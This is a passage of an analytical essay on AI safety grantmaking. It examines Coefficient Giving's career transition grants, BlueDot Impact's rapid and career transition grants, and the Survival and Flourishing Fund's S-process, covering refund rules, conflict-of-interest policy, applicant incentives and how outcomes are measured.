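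The two camps also disagree about what limits useful spending in the field, though both expect a great deal of new money. Lundin cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes from AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. He thinks the field lacks organisations that can use this money. Plenty of courses, fellowships and study grants develop people, but there is much less to help them start the organisations that would employ them. Founders are scarce too, but their number depends partly on how risky it is to start an organisation. Someone who faces months of uncertain fundraising will often keep a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Since organisations take time to grow, Lundin wants to make those grants before the large sums arrive.

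Parikh believes that spending billions of dollars well is limited less by evaluator hours than by the ability of people in the field to notice important considerations that others underrate and to act on them quickly. On this view, a fund could read every application promptly and still spend its money on the wrong projects. Lundin would probably answer that open applications help with that too, since they bring in ideas that no funder would have thought to request.

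The two positions are partly compatible, since a field can lack both organisations and the judgement to tell which ones it needs. But they lead to different uses of the next $50,000. If organisations are the constraint, the money should go to someone who might found one, and funding an engineer's six months of self-study looks less urgent. Lundin's fund still offers to pay for training, but he thinks the field already has plenty of study grants. On Parikh's view, the money might do more by letting an experienced researcher spend part of the week finding and funding neglected ideas.

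The expected funding may also arrive late or not at all. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote in September that $40 billion a year of it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person with relevant experience told him the chance was probably above 10%. Chen suspects that the field's older donors are also heavily invested in AI. Meanwhile, the Transformative AI Fund has little to spend. Its starting money would pay for about 21 grants at the old fund's average of about $43,000 each.

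## Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding

At the Long-Term Future Fund, career changes competed for money with research projects, books and new organisations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has a separate programme for them. It supports people preparing to work on global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and biological threats, and judges applicants mainly by what their preparation might lead to.

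According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, people may apply from any country and at any career stage. The money can pay for a degree, a postdoc, an unpaid internship, a professional certificate, an online course or a few months of independent study. Sample applicants include a recent physics PhD who needs six months to learn machine learning, a management consultant who wants three months to look for a way into the field, and a professor on a year's sabbatical.

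Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each. They add a half-page budget, a two-page CV and any university transcripts, and some have a short video interview. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* still allowed 500 words for each text. The lower limit saves applicants and reviewers time but, like the short EA Grants form, it puts unusual plans at a disadvantage. Within the limit, applicants also have to show that they have thought critically about which careers their plan could open and how those careers would reduce the risk, although the plan may be uncertain or even unlikely to work.

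Applications are rolling, and Coefficient Giving aims to review each within six weeks, or sooner if the applicant explains why they need a faster decision. Payment to individuals usually takes about three more weeks, so a grantee might have the money about nine weeks after applying. Six weeks is only a target, though, and the Long-Term Future Fund can take much longer than the eight weeks it promises. Coefficient reports that, across all its programmes, more than 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved were eventually paid, although it can't legally promise payment in advance.

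### Who judges the applications

Coefficient's staff may send applications to outside advisers, and applicants agree to this by applying. In May 2026 the programme announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, though Coefficient would still make the final decisions. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety and makes its own career transition grants.

Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships that could affect their work. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially. They update it at least once a year, and they must tell their manager and the other approvers about any conflict when an investigation begins. The legal team then recommends what to do. Telling the approvers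 may be enough for a mild conflict, but a more serious one requires an independent reviewer to assess the application or the investigator to withdraw. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer exists. Such reviewers are harder to find in a narrow specialism, where these ties are also most common, so an investigator with a conflict is more likely to stay involved there.

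Staff should also politely refuse gifts from grantees and applicants, and must declare any gift they accept that is worth more than $50. They need approval before taking outside pay. Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards, and forbids them from trading on confidential information or trading in companies on a restricted list.

The mentoring rule probably matters most for this programme, since newcomers often enter the field through a course or a mentor. But the published rules apply to Coefficient's staff and do not mention outside advisers or BlueDot's evaluators. One of the programme's best-known grantees took a BlueDot course before applying. If a similar person had applied in May 2026, BlueDot might have been assessing its own former student. Separate rules may cover that situation, but an applicant would have to ask whether they exist.

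### From scholarships to career changes

The programme began in 2020 for people early in their careers. The announcement *Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future* describes it as primarily for graduate study, with some support for other one-off career-building activities. It served people who did not qualify for a separate biosecurity careers programme. Open Philanthropy later opened it to people of any age and experience, folded its biosecurity scholarship into it and gave it its present name.

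The team's former head, Claire, explained the thinking behind such schemes in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* in March 2022. The team had come to believe that most of what it wanted to fund would clear its threshold, so further evaluation seldom changed a decision. Staff hours had become scarcer than money. Claire thought that scholarships and other short-term support did less good per dollar than, for example, paying an organisation to advise people on their careers, but might do more good per hour of work by people already in the field because they needed much less of it. This was some months before FTX collapsed, when money for this work looked plentiful.

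The published totals are as follows.

| Funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Early-career funding, 2021 | about $1.77 million |
| Early-career funding, February 2022 | about $4.83 million |
| Career development and transitions, 2022 to November 2024 | $6.76 million |
| Career development and transitions, 2022 to June 2025 | $7.49 million |

Open Philanthropy published the first figure. The others come from Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* and *Support for career development and transitions*, and Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. The last row includes the amount in the row above it. It may also include some of the February 2022 money, since both cover that year, so the total is between $9.3 million and $14.1 million.

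The programme's published total grew by about $727,000 in the seven months between the last two updates, or roughly $104,000 a month, compared with an average of about $193,000 a month over the previous 35 months. Spending may have slowed, or the total may omit the newest grants, because Coefficient usually takes a few months to publish a grant. The latest total is also 18 months old, so it doesn't cover 2026.

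### Paying only where it makes a difference

Coefficient Giving wants the programme to fund people who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding has serious restrictions, as when a doctoral stipend limits their choice of topic or requires them to teach. It may therefore reject a promising applicant who already has equivalent support.

If the rule works as intended, the money goes to someone who would otherwise have had none. It still looks like a penalty for initiative, because someone who spends a month applying for scholarships and wins one may get nothing from Coefficient, while someone who never applied gets the full amount. But the scholarship winner keeps the scholarship and loses only the chance to be funded twice.

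The rule is harder to apply to people whose other support is uncertain. Suppose two applicants ask for the same sum, and the first would do three times as much good as the second. If the first already has a scholarship, a grant to them adds almost nothing, and the second is the better choice. If the first has only an even chance of winning one, and could not do the work without funding, the grant adds, on average, half of their contribution. That is still one and a half times what the second would do, so a funder that has to decide before the scholarship results come out should prefer the first.

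Applicants have some control over that timing. They can apply to Coefficient before other funders and truthfully write that they have no other funding. Those who already have a stipend have a reason to emphasize its teaching duties. A simple question about other funding rewards both tactics. It would help to ask what applicants will do if Coefficient rejects them and whom else they have approached. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes a test closer to this, based on what the money would change, such as allowing an earlier start. It does not require that the move be impossible without the grant.

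The rule also invites adverse selection. Some people lack other support because they applied for it and were rejected, perhaps because a university saw a weakness that does not show in 500 words. Others had nowhere to apply, because few scholarships pay a mid-career engineer to study alone. The programme can make the most difference to the second group, and evaluators have to tell the two apart.

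### When a grantee's circumstances change

The same reasoning applies after the award. Grantees must tell Coefficient about other income during the grant period, including wages, fellowships and other grants, and students must report changes to their enrolment. This duty was missing from the September 2025 programme page but is listed among the funding criteria on the 2026 page. That is an improvement, because people should know about a possible refund before they plan around the money.

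Open Philanthropy published the detailed policy in 2025, with one set of rules for degrees and another for internships, independent study and career exploration. The rules are all defaults, and staff can make exceptions.

| What changes | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| The grantee takes a full-time job or stops the funded activity | They return money in proportion to the time left |
| They join a paid programme, take temporary work or receive a grant for another purpose | The grant pauses and resumes afterwards, with no extra money |
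| They take part-time work | The grant period grows by a week for every 40 hours of paid work |
| They receive another grant for the same purpose | They return the money for the overlapping period, unless the other funder confirms that it meant to top up the grant |
| They finish or leave a degree early | They return money in proportion to the time left, as far as the university allows |
| They withdraw from a degree temporarily | The grant pauses |
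| They switch to part-time study and graduate later | The grant period grows, and remaining stipend payments may become smaller and more frequent |

Pauses and extensions normally add up to no more than six months. Students who reduce their hours without delaying graduation return part of their funding for tuition and living costs. Students must report any other award above $1,000 for the same expenses, and staff decide what to do case by case.

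If someone receives $60,000 for six months of independent study and starts a full-time job after four months, the funder asks by default for a third of the grant back, or $20,000, because two of the six months remain.

Open Philanthropy gives an example of how part-time work affects a grant. A person receives a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study but works 20 hours a week elsewhere during the last two months. They have missed the equivalent of one month of study, so the grant runs for seven months. If they prefer to stop after six, they return $5,000.

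The pause rule lets a grantee accept a place on a paid mentoring programme and return to the remaining months of the grant afterwards. They therefore still have some money if the programme doesn't lead to another opportunity.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, an organisation with a restricted grant returns whatever it has not spent or formally committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. An individual's refund depends on time rather than spending, so if the person with $60,000 has spent $50,000 by the fourth month on moving house, course fees and rent, they still owe $20,000 by default but have only $10,000 left.

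### Do refunds discourage early success?

A grantee who finds a job quickly, as the programme hopes, has to refund the grant money for the remaining months. Whether this discourages them from starting early depends on what the job pays. The $60,000 grant is worth $10,000 a month. If the new job pays $12,000 a month, a grantee who starts two months before the grant ends earns $24,000 and refunds $20,000, so they come out $4,000 ahead. If it pays $8,000 a month, they lose $4,000 by starting early and would be better off asking the employer for a start date two months later and keeping the whole grant.

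The funder may lose more from that delay than it gains from the refund. The programme aims to get capable people into the field sooner, and a two-month vacancy undoes part of what the grant paid for. Grantees also may not have enough cash to pay the refund. At the illustrative 25% tax rate used earlier, a grantee may already have paid $5,000 in tax on the $20,000 they have to return, and how easily they can recover that tax depends on where they live.

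But a grantee who kept all the money would be paid twice for the same two months, when the $20,000 could support another applicant for two months at the same rate. Refunds also make early approval easier, because an evaluator who is unsure whether an applicant will win a university stipend can approve the grant knowing that most of the money will come back if the stipend arrives. Without refunds, the funder would have to investigate more before deciding, or refuse more people who have good prospects elsewhere.

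Refunds are probably modest. The programme spent a little over $2 million a year between 2022 and mid-2025. If one grantee in five returned a third of their grant, refunds would total about $140,000 a year, enough for three grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's average size. Almost no information on actual refunds is public. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces a grant page for a related scholarship scheme. Open Philanthropy reduced that scheme's total after $700 was returned in September 2020.

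A partial refund would keep most of the benefit. If the person with the $8,000-a-month job had to return only half of the $20,000, they would be $6,000 better off starting immediately than waiting. The funder would give up $10,000 to have someone in the job two months earlier, which seems a good price for a job worth funding. The case for a full refund is stronger when a year of a degree remains, because more money is at stake and few employers would hold a job open that long.

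### A bridge to a job that may not exist

When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team that runs the programme, described the programme's grants as one-off by default. Most last less than a year, and doctorates were the main exception he could think of. When the programme funds independent research, staff sometimes say explicitly that renewal is unlikely. Putz's impression was that most grantees understand this and do not reapply, and he guessed that most of them find paid positions in under a year.

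Critics think this is risky for the people funded. One warned against quitting a job for a single year's funding, because a career change usually takes longer and few organisations then had the money to hire people for work the critic considered good. This critic advised applicants to negotiate for two or three years, or to find a second funder who would cover another year if the first stopped. Another wanted funders to allow at least two years of initial exploration, require few results, and decide whether to continue based on how the person's thinking was developing. A related complaint is that new researchers may need a year of study before they can do a useful project, and that two years away can keep them from returning to their old career.

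*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer, an independent researcher who was not a grantee of this programme, calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible.

Putz's answer is a good one for grantees who can expect to find a job. They can plan for the funding to end if they know when it will, and a software engineer who spends six months preparing for a job in information security needs only temporary support. The answer is less helpful to people whose work no organisation wants to hire them for, since knowing the end date does not give them a job. The two sides disagree mostly about how many grantees are in that position. Claire's 2022 update reported strong competition for the most promising hires, but still many more applicants than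 jobs. Lundin's more recent complaint that the field trains more people than it can employ suggests that the problem persists.

Longer grants also have risks. A funder that promises three years of support to someone without a track record may not find out until late in the grant that it chose badly. Sceptics of open-ended stipends add that young researchers also need mentors and regular feedback. Coefficient Giving used to offer early-career people a longer commitment of two years through the Century Fellowship, but the programme closed to applications in September 2023. People who want several years of support now have to look mainly to doctoral funding, including the Vitalik Buterin fellowships.

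A cheaper improvement would be to treat the first months of a new job as a pause in the grant, which the policy already allows for temporary work. A grantee who lost a job during a three-month trial period could then use the rest of the grant. Grantees would have to refund unused money only once the job proved secure, and Coefficient would not have to promise anyone a second grant.

### What happened to the grantees

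Putz's guess about paid positions is the closest thing to a published success rate. Coefficient does not report how many people have applied to the programme, how many it has funded or how many still work in the field two years later. An outsider would struggle to review the programme the way Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that most pages about grants to individuals have left out recipients' names since 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* adds that some database entries combine similar grants, as this programme's do.

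The current page instead profiles four grantees. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. She later helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of whether people can trick language models into giving harmful answers, and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu used one grant to move from constitutional law to AI governance and a second to start a doctorate at Cambridge. Robi Rahman, a chemical engineer by background, spent four months on part-time study and internships before joining the research organisation Epoch AI.

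Bryce Cai's grant is the best example of how the programme treats exploratory work. He planned to spend three to six months on introductory projects in AI safety, but was offered an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Coefficient supported the change of plan, which a grant tied to his original milestones would have made harder. During the internship he built a test of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him full-time.

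These are real successes, but Coefficient Giving chose them, and readers do not know how many grants it chose from. If the average grant were the same size as the Long-Term Future Fund's, $7.49 million would have paid for about 174 grants. Even if only one in ten had gone well, Coefficient would have had about 17 successes to choose from.

The stories also give little idea of what would have happened without the money. Cai estimated his move would have come several months later. Abungu thought he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate. Jack Parker, a former mathematics teacher featured on the 2025 page, was fairly confident he could not have made the change "nearly as smoothly, if at all". So the effect ranges from a few months' head start to perhaps a whole career, even among people the funder picked as examples.

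Claire's team did research its earlier grants, though it looked at them in general rather than at this programme. People whose work its advisers considered promising often said that projects the team had funded had helped them get into that work. This is encouraging, but a survey of people who succeeded cannot show how many others received similar help and left the field.

Coefficient Giving could learn a lot from information it already collects. Its notification policy requires grantees to report a full-time job that begins before the grant ends, so staff should know how often this happens. They could learn the rest by sending each grantee one message a year or two later. Sending the same message to applicants whom the programme narrowly refused would provide the comparison that Sempere's review lacked. The funder used a similar measure in a separate 2026 call for organisations that help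 people change careers, judging proposals by how many high-impact career moves they could bring about for the money.

However, it would be a mistake for Coefficient Giving to judge its programme by job placements alone. The easiest way to raise the placement rate is to fund people who are already almost employable, and many of them would have found a job without the grant. Claire warned in 2022 that the team might favour grants with impressive numbers or credentials. Following up rejected applicants as well would guard against this.

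## BlueDot Impact's rapid grants and career transition grants

BlueDot Impact, which helped Coefficient Giving assess career applications in 2026, is mainly a training organisation. Its free courses on AI safety and biosecurity take 25 to 40 hours each, and it says it has more than 10,000 alumni. It also makes grants, mostly through two schemes. Rapid grants pay for small projects, short periods of exploration, and costs such as travel or computing. Career transition grants pay people to leave their jobs and spend a fixed period moving into the field.

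The table gives the rules and totals as of late November 2026, from BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, *Grants* and career transition pages. The averages are calculated from the totals.

| | Rapid grants | Career transition grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size | up to $20,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Time to apply | about 15 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| Time to decide | about 5 days | about 2 weeks |
| Commitment | the agreed project | full-time |
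| Reporting | a short report within 60 days of finishing | weekly updates, regular check-ins and a final report |
| Awarded so far | $4.3 million in 1,359 grants | $5.3 million in 84 grants |
| Average grant | about $3,200 | about $63,000 |

BlueDot also has a scheme for journalists and other media creators, which has awarded $803,000 in 11 grants, and one for new projects and organisations, which has awarded $1.5 million in 19 grants.

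### Matching scrutiny to the size of the grant

The average career transition grant is about 20 times as large as the average rapid grant, so BlueDot has reason to check it more carefully. Suppose a call with an applicant costs $100 of staff time, and its only benefit is that it sometimes stops a grant that would have achieved nothing. For career transition grants of average size, calls pay for themselves if about one in 630 stops such a grant, compared with one in 32 for rapid grants of average size.

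BlueDot interviews selected applicants for career transition grants. It may also consult an expert or contact a reference, but only when the answer could materially affect the decision. This should spare applicants the calls that evaluators make for reassurance after they have decided. For rapid grants, BlueDot said in April 2026 that it might hold a quick call about requests above $5,000.

The calculation covers only wasted money, though. BlueDot funds biosecurity as well as AI safety, and a few hundred dollars for computing or laboratory supplies could enable an experiment too dangerous to run. Its published exclusions for rapid grants cover party politics, unlawful activity and work outside its charitable purposes, none of which would rule out a lawful but dangerous experiment. In Parikh's experience at the Long-Term Future Fund, less experienced evaluators often failed to notice this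 kind of harm. A scheme with light checks should therefore refer applications on some subjects to a specialist, however small the grant.

The $20,000 boundary also gives applicants a good reason to ask for less than that if they can manage on it. Someone who asks for $19,000 fills in a short form and writes one report, while someone who asks for $21,000 has to work full-time and send weekly updates. BlueDot moves applications between schemes when people choose the wrong one, but it can't easily tell whether an applicant kept the budget low to avoid the stricter requirements. Monthly updates for grants of, say, $10,000 to $40,000 would make the requirements increase more gradually.

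BlueDot has also tried making grants in stages. Under its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, students on a project course could apply for $50 to $100 for initial experiments, then apply again for up to $500 once they had promising results. The results of the small grant gave the evaluator much better evidence than a proposal could. But if an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, a 15-minute form costs $12.50, an eighth to a quarter of the first grant. Staging would make more sense for someone who wants $15,000 and could learn a lot from the first $2,000.

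### From 77 grants to 1,359

Rapid grants began in 2024 as help for students with their course projects. The original scheme, described in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, let current participants and course facilitators claim £50 to £1,000 for expenses such as computing, research papers and conference tickets. BlueDot did not pay for their time, and it reimbursed them after they had spent the money. Reimbursement protected BlueDot from paying for things nobody bought, but it meant that the people the scheme was meant for, who could not otherwise afford their projects, had to find the money first.

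On 14 April 2026, Joshua Landes announced on the EA Forum that BlueDot Impact had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that. It had made 77 grants over the previous few months, mostly for computing and access to AI models, with an average of about $650. By 23 November the total was 86 times as large, with about 18 times as many grants and an average grant about five times as big.

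Rule changes probably explain most of the increase in grant size. The April announcement raised the maximum to $10,000, and BlueDot later doubled it. That spring, the scheme did not usually cover living expenses, and people who had not started their projects needed a stronger case, according to a copy of the rules in Granted AI's *Rapid Grants*. BlueDot now pays for applicants' time and living costs, and two months of rent and food usually cost far more than a student's computing bill. It also encourages people to apply for time to explore or begin something new.

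The number of grants grew partly because more people could apply. In the spring, as Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Rapid Grants* shows, the scheme was open only to BlueDot's students, alumni, facilitators and active community members. By November, people outside that network could apply too. Staff had also approached some people and suggested that they seek money for work they were already doing. Approaching people is a good way to find able candidates who would never think of applying, but a grant may make little difference if the work was going well without it.

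BlueDot also had money to expand. Good Ventures lists a three-year, $25.6 million general support grant from Open Philanthropy, which BlueDot can spend as it sees fit. That comes to about $8.5 million a year, and BlueDot also has to pay for courses and staff. Its four grant schemes have awarded about $11.9 million, apparently most of it since April, so BlueDot has probably found other donors or is spending its reserves quickly.

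Some of the growth may come from how BlueDot counts. BlueDot previously offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 through an AGI Strategy Fund, which it recommended to people whose costs the small grants did not cover. If the November total includes even 40 of those grants at an average of $30,000, they account for $1.2 million of it but hardly change the number of rapid grants.

BlueDot made about 40 rapid grants a week between April and November, a pace it can keep up only by spending very little time on each application. EA Grants spent about 38 staff hours on each of its grants in 2017, and at that rate 40 grants a week would take 38 people working full-time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants.

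### Choosing people who have already started

In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's career transition grants were still a plan, called *The Bridge*, for people with strong track records who were ready to leave their careers. BlueDot argued in the plan that the field mainly lacked the right people willing to commit fully, rather than ideas or money. By late April it was taking applications, again mainly from its own network. Applicants sent a proposal of one or two pages, which has since been replaced by a form that puts more weight on evidence.

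BlueDot Impact now wants applicants to show concrete recent action, such as research, technical or policy work, writing, or organising. Applicants link to their best work, and those without any in AI safety can send something comparable, such as a civil servant's published analysis of drug regulation. They also list milestones (expected outputs, tests and decision points) and explain how their work could eventually reduce the risk of catastrophe.

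Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund supports this preference for what applicants have done over what they intend to do, but the preference can shut out people who cannot afford to work unpaid. BlueDot's two schemes could partly solve that problem, since a rapid grant can pay for a few weeks of work that the applicant then uses as evidence for a larger grant. BlueDot could show how well this works by publishing how many of its 84 career transition grantees had a rapid grant first.

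BlueDot asks applicants for a serious hypothesis about how they might contribute, a way to test it, and work that will be valuable even if the hypothesis is wrong. It doesn't require a fixed career plan. In April, it told applicants that it did not have in mind "six months alone with a laptop". Suppose a software engineer wants to find out whether they would be good at interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Instead of reading for three months, they could spend that time repeating a published experiment and releasing the code. Other researchers would then have a useful check on a result, even if the engineer discovered that they disliked the work.

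This favours people whose fields produce results quickly. A mathematician may need four months of reading before they can contribute anything, and would have little to show after three. BlueDot also considers a master's degree or doctorate an indirect route into the field for most people and won't pay for one, though it allows exceptions. Under the present rules, BlueDot might well have refused to fund the master's degree that Alexandra Souly used to get into AI safety research.

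### What the money has to change

BlueDot's applicants have to explain what the grant would change, which could be the timing, focus, ambition or quality of their work, or the chance that they make the move at all. This can be better than a strict test of need. Suppose three people each ask for $60,000, and we measure each grant by the months of work in the field it adds over the next five years.

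- Ana has savings and will move in nine months anyway. The grant lets her start now, so it adds nine months.
- Ben has a 20% chance of moving without the grant and a 50% chance with it. The grant adds 30% of 60 months, or 18 months.
- Chloe cannot move without the grant and has a 10% chance of succeeding with it. The grant adds six months.

A funder that supported only people who couldn't make the move without its help would choose Chloe, who adds the least. Ben would do best under BlueDot's test, assuming the three are equally good at the work. Coefficient Giving's rule is less strict than the first funder's, because it depends on whether people can find enough funding elsewhere rather than whether they could move at all.

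BlueDot's first scheme, in 2024, used a stricter test, funding people who could not reasonably afford what their projects needed. That test made sense for computing bills, which a student either could or could not pay. It works less well for careers, where money can affect how soon someone changes career and what they attempt.

But the softer test is harder to check. An applicant can show a funder a rejection letter from a university, but nobody can verify that a grant would make them more ambitious. Ana has an incentive to say that she might never move without the money. BlueDot could follow up six months later with the people it refused. If most of them were doing the proposed work anyway, it would know that its applicants exaggerate.

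### Job offers and the legal form of the grant

Career transition grantees who find a full-time job return any remaining funds. BlueDot does not specify in its public rules whether "remaining" means unspent money or the share of the grant for unused months. Coefficient Giving uses unused months by default. Grantees should settle this before signing, especially if they plan to spend heavily at the start.

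BlueDot says its grants are not for people with a part-time role, whereas Coefficient extends the grant period when a grantee takes a part-time job. BlueDot's rule keeps grantees focused on changing careers, but it could hinder a common route into a new field. An organisation that isn't ready to hire someone full-time may first offer them two days a week, and a BlueDot grantee would have to refuse, negotiate an exception or give up the grant.

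The grant agreement also states that the grantee is not BlueDot's employee, worker or contractor. BlueDot describes the money as a fellowship grant rather than a salary or a payment for services. It is a UK organisation and does not issue the US tax forms that employers and clients send to people they pay. The distinction makes sense because grantees choose work that serves their own move into the field, rather than doing work for BlueDot. If BlueDot employed them, it could also owe them benefits such as holiday pay.

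Under US tax guidance, whether a grant counts as pay for work depends on what the recipient has to do for the money, whatever the contract calls it. Full-time work, weekly updates and milestones could make a grant look more like a job, although reporting on one's own project isn't the same as working for the funder. BlueDot leaves grantees to get their own tax advice.

The agreement's wording also rules out paying researchers in India a fee for services, but BlueDot will not send money to India anyway, or to China and 21 other countries and territories. India and China together have about a third of the world's people. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country.

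### Weekly updates

Career transition grantees send BlueDot a brief update every week, whereas Foresight Institute asks for only two reports a year. The time spent writing is not much of an objection to weekly updates. If each one takes half an hour, a grantee spends about 13 hours on them over a six-month grant, or a little over 1% of their working time.

Newcomers may benefit a good deal, because a person who has just left a job has no manager and often no colleagues, and can spend two months on a problem that an experienced researcher would quickly recognise as hopeless. Grantees also talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot, who helps them decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and may introduce them to people who know the subject better. This partly addresses the complaint that open-ended stipends leave young researchers without mentors or feedback.

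Weekly updates could lead grantees to choose work that looks good at the end of each week. In April, BlueDot Impact asked grantees what they had done and learned, who they had talked to and how their thinking was evolving. Under the November rules, grantees report what they produced, what evidence they gathered, how their thinking changed and how they are progressing against their milestones. A week of failed experiments can still count as evidence, so the new questions leave room for exploration. But someone who spends a month trying to understand a difficult idea will have three or four updates with nothing under "produced", and may switch to an easier problem to avoid that.

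The adviser's position makes this worse, because a grantee who is stuck has to admit it to someone who works for the organisation that could cut the project short or refuse further support. BlueDot could ask someone outside the grant team to advise grantees and pass on only what the team needs to know. It could also let grantees move from weekly to monthly updates after two or three months, once it trusts their judgement. Grantees with research experience could start with monthly ones.

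Frequent updates also take staff time. If all 84 grantees were active and staff spent 15 minutes reading and answering each update, the work would take 21 hours a week. The duties in BlueDot's job advertisement, *Program Lead, Career Transition Grants* (Effective Altruism Opportunities Board), included designing support that could grow with the number of grantees. If BlueDot takes on several hundred people without more advisers, many updates will go unread, and grantees will soon notice.

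BlueDot could test the value of weekly reporting by randomly assigning some grantees to weekly updates and others to monthly ones. With 84 people split into two equal groups, the test would reliably detect only a large difference. If half of one group found work in the field, about four-fifths of the other would have to do so for the difference to be reliably detected. The test could miss a smaller benefit that would still be worth having.

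### Applicants BlueDot already knows

Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course to get a grant. But BlueDot warns that its students, alumni and facilitators, and active members of the wider AI safety and biosecurity communities, are more likely to succeed when applying for rapid grants. This could mean that evaluators favour people they know, or just that people who have studied the subject tend to send better applications. Only the first would disadvantage an equally able outsider, so BlueDot should say which it means.

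Evaluators would understandably prefer people they know. A facilitator may have spent many hours watching a student argue, write and respond to criticism, and can describe the student to an evaluator in five minutes. A stranger's application contains only what fits into a 15-minute form. Suppose BlueDot funds people who seem to have at least a 60% chance of using the money well, and two equally capable people apply. The form alone might justify an estimate of 55% for both. If a facilitator's recommendation raises one estimate to 75%, BlueDot funds that person and rejects the other because it has less information about them.

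Finding out more about strangers would take staff time on every application, which adds up quickly at 40 grants a week. But the quicker method has the same weakness that a former evaluator saw at the Long-Term Future Fund, where people with little time relied on their own networks. Outsiders with unusual ideas are also the applicants least likely to have another funder, so refusing them may do more harm than it seems to.

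BlueDot's free courses lower the barrier somewhat by giving outsiders a way to become known, but they take 25 to 40 hours, which a student can find more easily than a doctor with children. A small first grant would work better for people who already know the subject. BlueDot could give a promising stranger $500 and decide on the rest after seeing what they did with it, as it did with the students on its project course. This would carry little risk for BlueDot, and the grantee wouldn't have to take a course first.

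### Results so far

BlueDot does not appear to have published results for the grantees of either scheme. None of its blog posts from April to November 2026 has a title about such results. BlueDot reports that 25% of its course graduates find impactful roles within six months, but this is weak evidence about the grants. Most graduates have presumably never had a grant, and BlueDot does not compare graduates with similar people who did not take a course. If some of the successful graduates did have grants, the figure also combines the effect of the grants with that of the course.

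It is early to expect much from the career transition grants. BlueDot was still designing the scheme in March, so few of the grants can be more than about eight months old. If grantees receive around $6,000 a month, the average grant lasts more than ten months, and most of the people funded so far are still being paid. BlueDot plans to collect a report from each grantee when their grant ends and may follow up later.

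The rapid grants are easier to study now because many have probably finished and BlueDot publishes a list of grantees who agree to be named. Someone could pick 100 of the listed grants at random and check what became of each project, as Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund. That would give the success rate among listed grants to within about ten percentage points, but it would miss grantees who preferred not to be listed.

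## The S-process at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) never have to agree on grants. Each works out how they would spend the money if it were theirs alone, and an algorithm called the S-process combines their plans into one set of grants. By contrast, one team decides on each application at Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, and the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators voted when they disagreed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has provided most of SFF's money, and an organisation called SFC runs SFF. Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the software. In 2026 the team launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a version of the S-process and accepts applications from individuals.

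### How the S-process divides the money

SFF calls its evaluators recommenders. For each project they assess, they write a note and draw a curve called a marginal value function. The curve shows how much good the recommender expects the next dollar to do, given how much money the project already has. It usually slopes down. For example, a researcher's first $40,000 might pay for six months of work that would not otherwise happen, while the next $10,000 pays for a faster computer.

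Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has taken part in SFF's rounds four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* how the curves determine grants. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn an evaluator's money goes to the project with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves.

In a small example, Rosa and Tom control $40,000 each, and every turn moves $20,000. The table shows how much good each of them expects a dollar to do, on a scale where only comparisons matter.

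| Project | Evaluator | First $20,000 | Second $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Rosa | 10 | 6 |
| Interpretability research | Tom | 8 | 3 |
| Training course | Rosa | 7 | 5 |
| Training course | Tom | 2 | 1 |
| Policy paper | Rosa | 1 | 0 |
| Policy paper | Tom | 6 | 4 |

Rosa goes first and gives $20,000 to the interpretability research. Tom would have given his first $20,000 to the research too, but he values a second $20,000 for it at only 3, so he funds the policy paper instead. Rosa then funds the course, which she values at 7, rather than more research, which she values at 6. Tom gives the rest of his money to the paper. The research and the course get $20,000 each, and the paper gets $40,000.

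If Tom had gone first, the research would have received $40,000 and the paper $20,000. Smaller turns make the order matter much less, because Rosa and Tom then share the cost of the research until one of them prefers something else. Tom could still save money by pretending to dislike the research and letting Rosa pay for it. Mowshowitz concedes that evaluators can game the system a little, but he thinks the others would notice, and SFF excludes people who try it.

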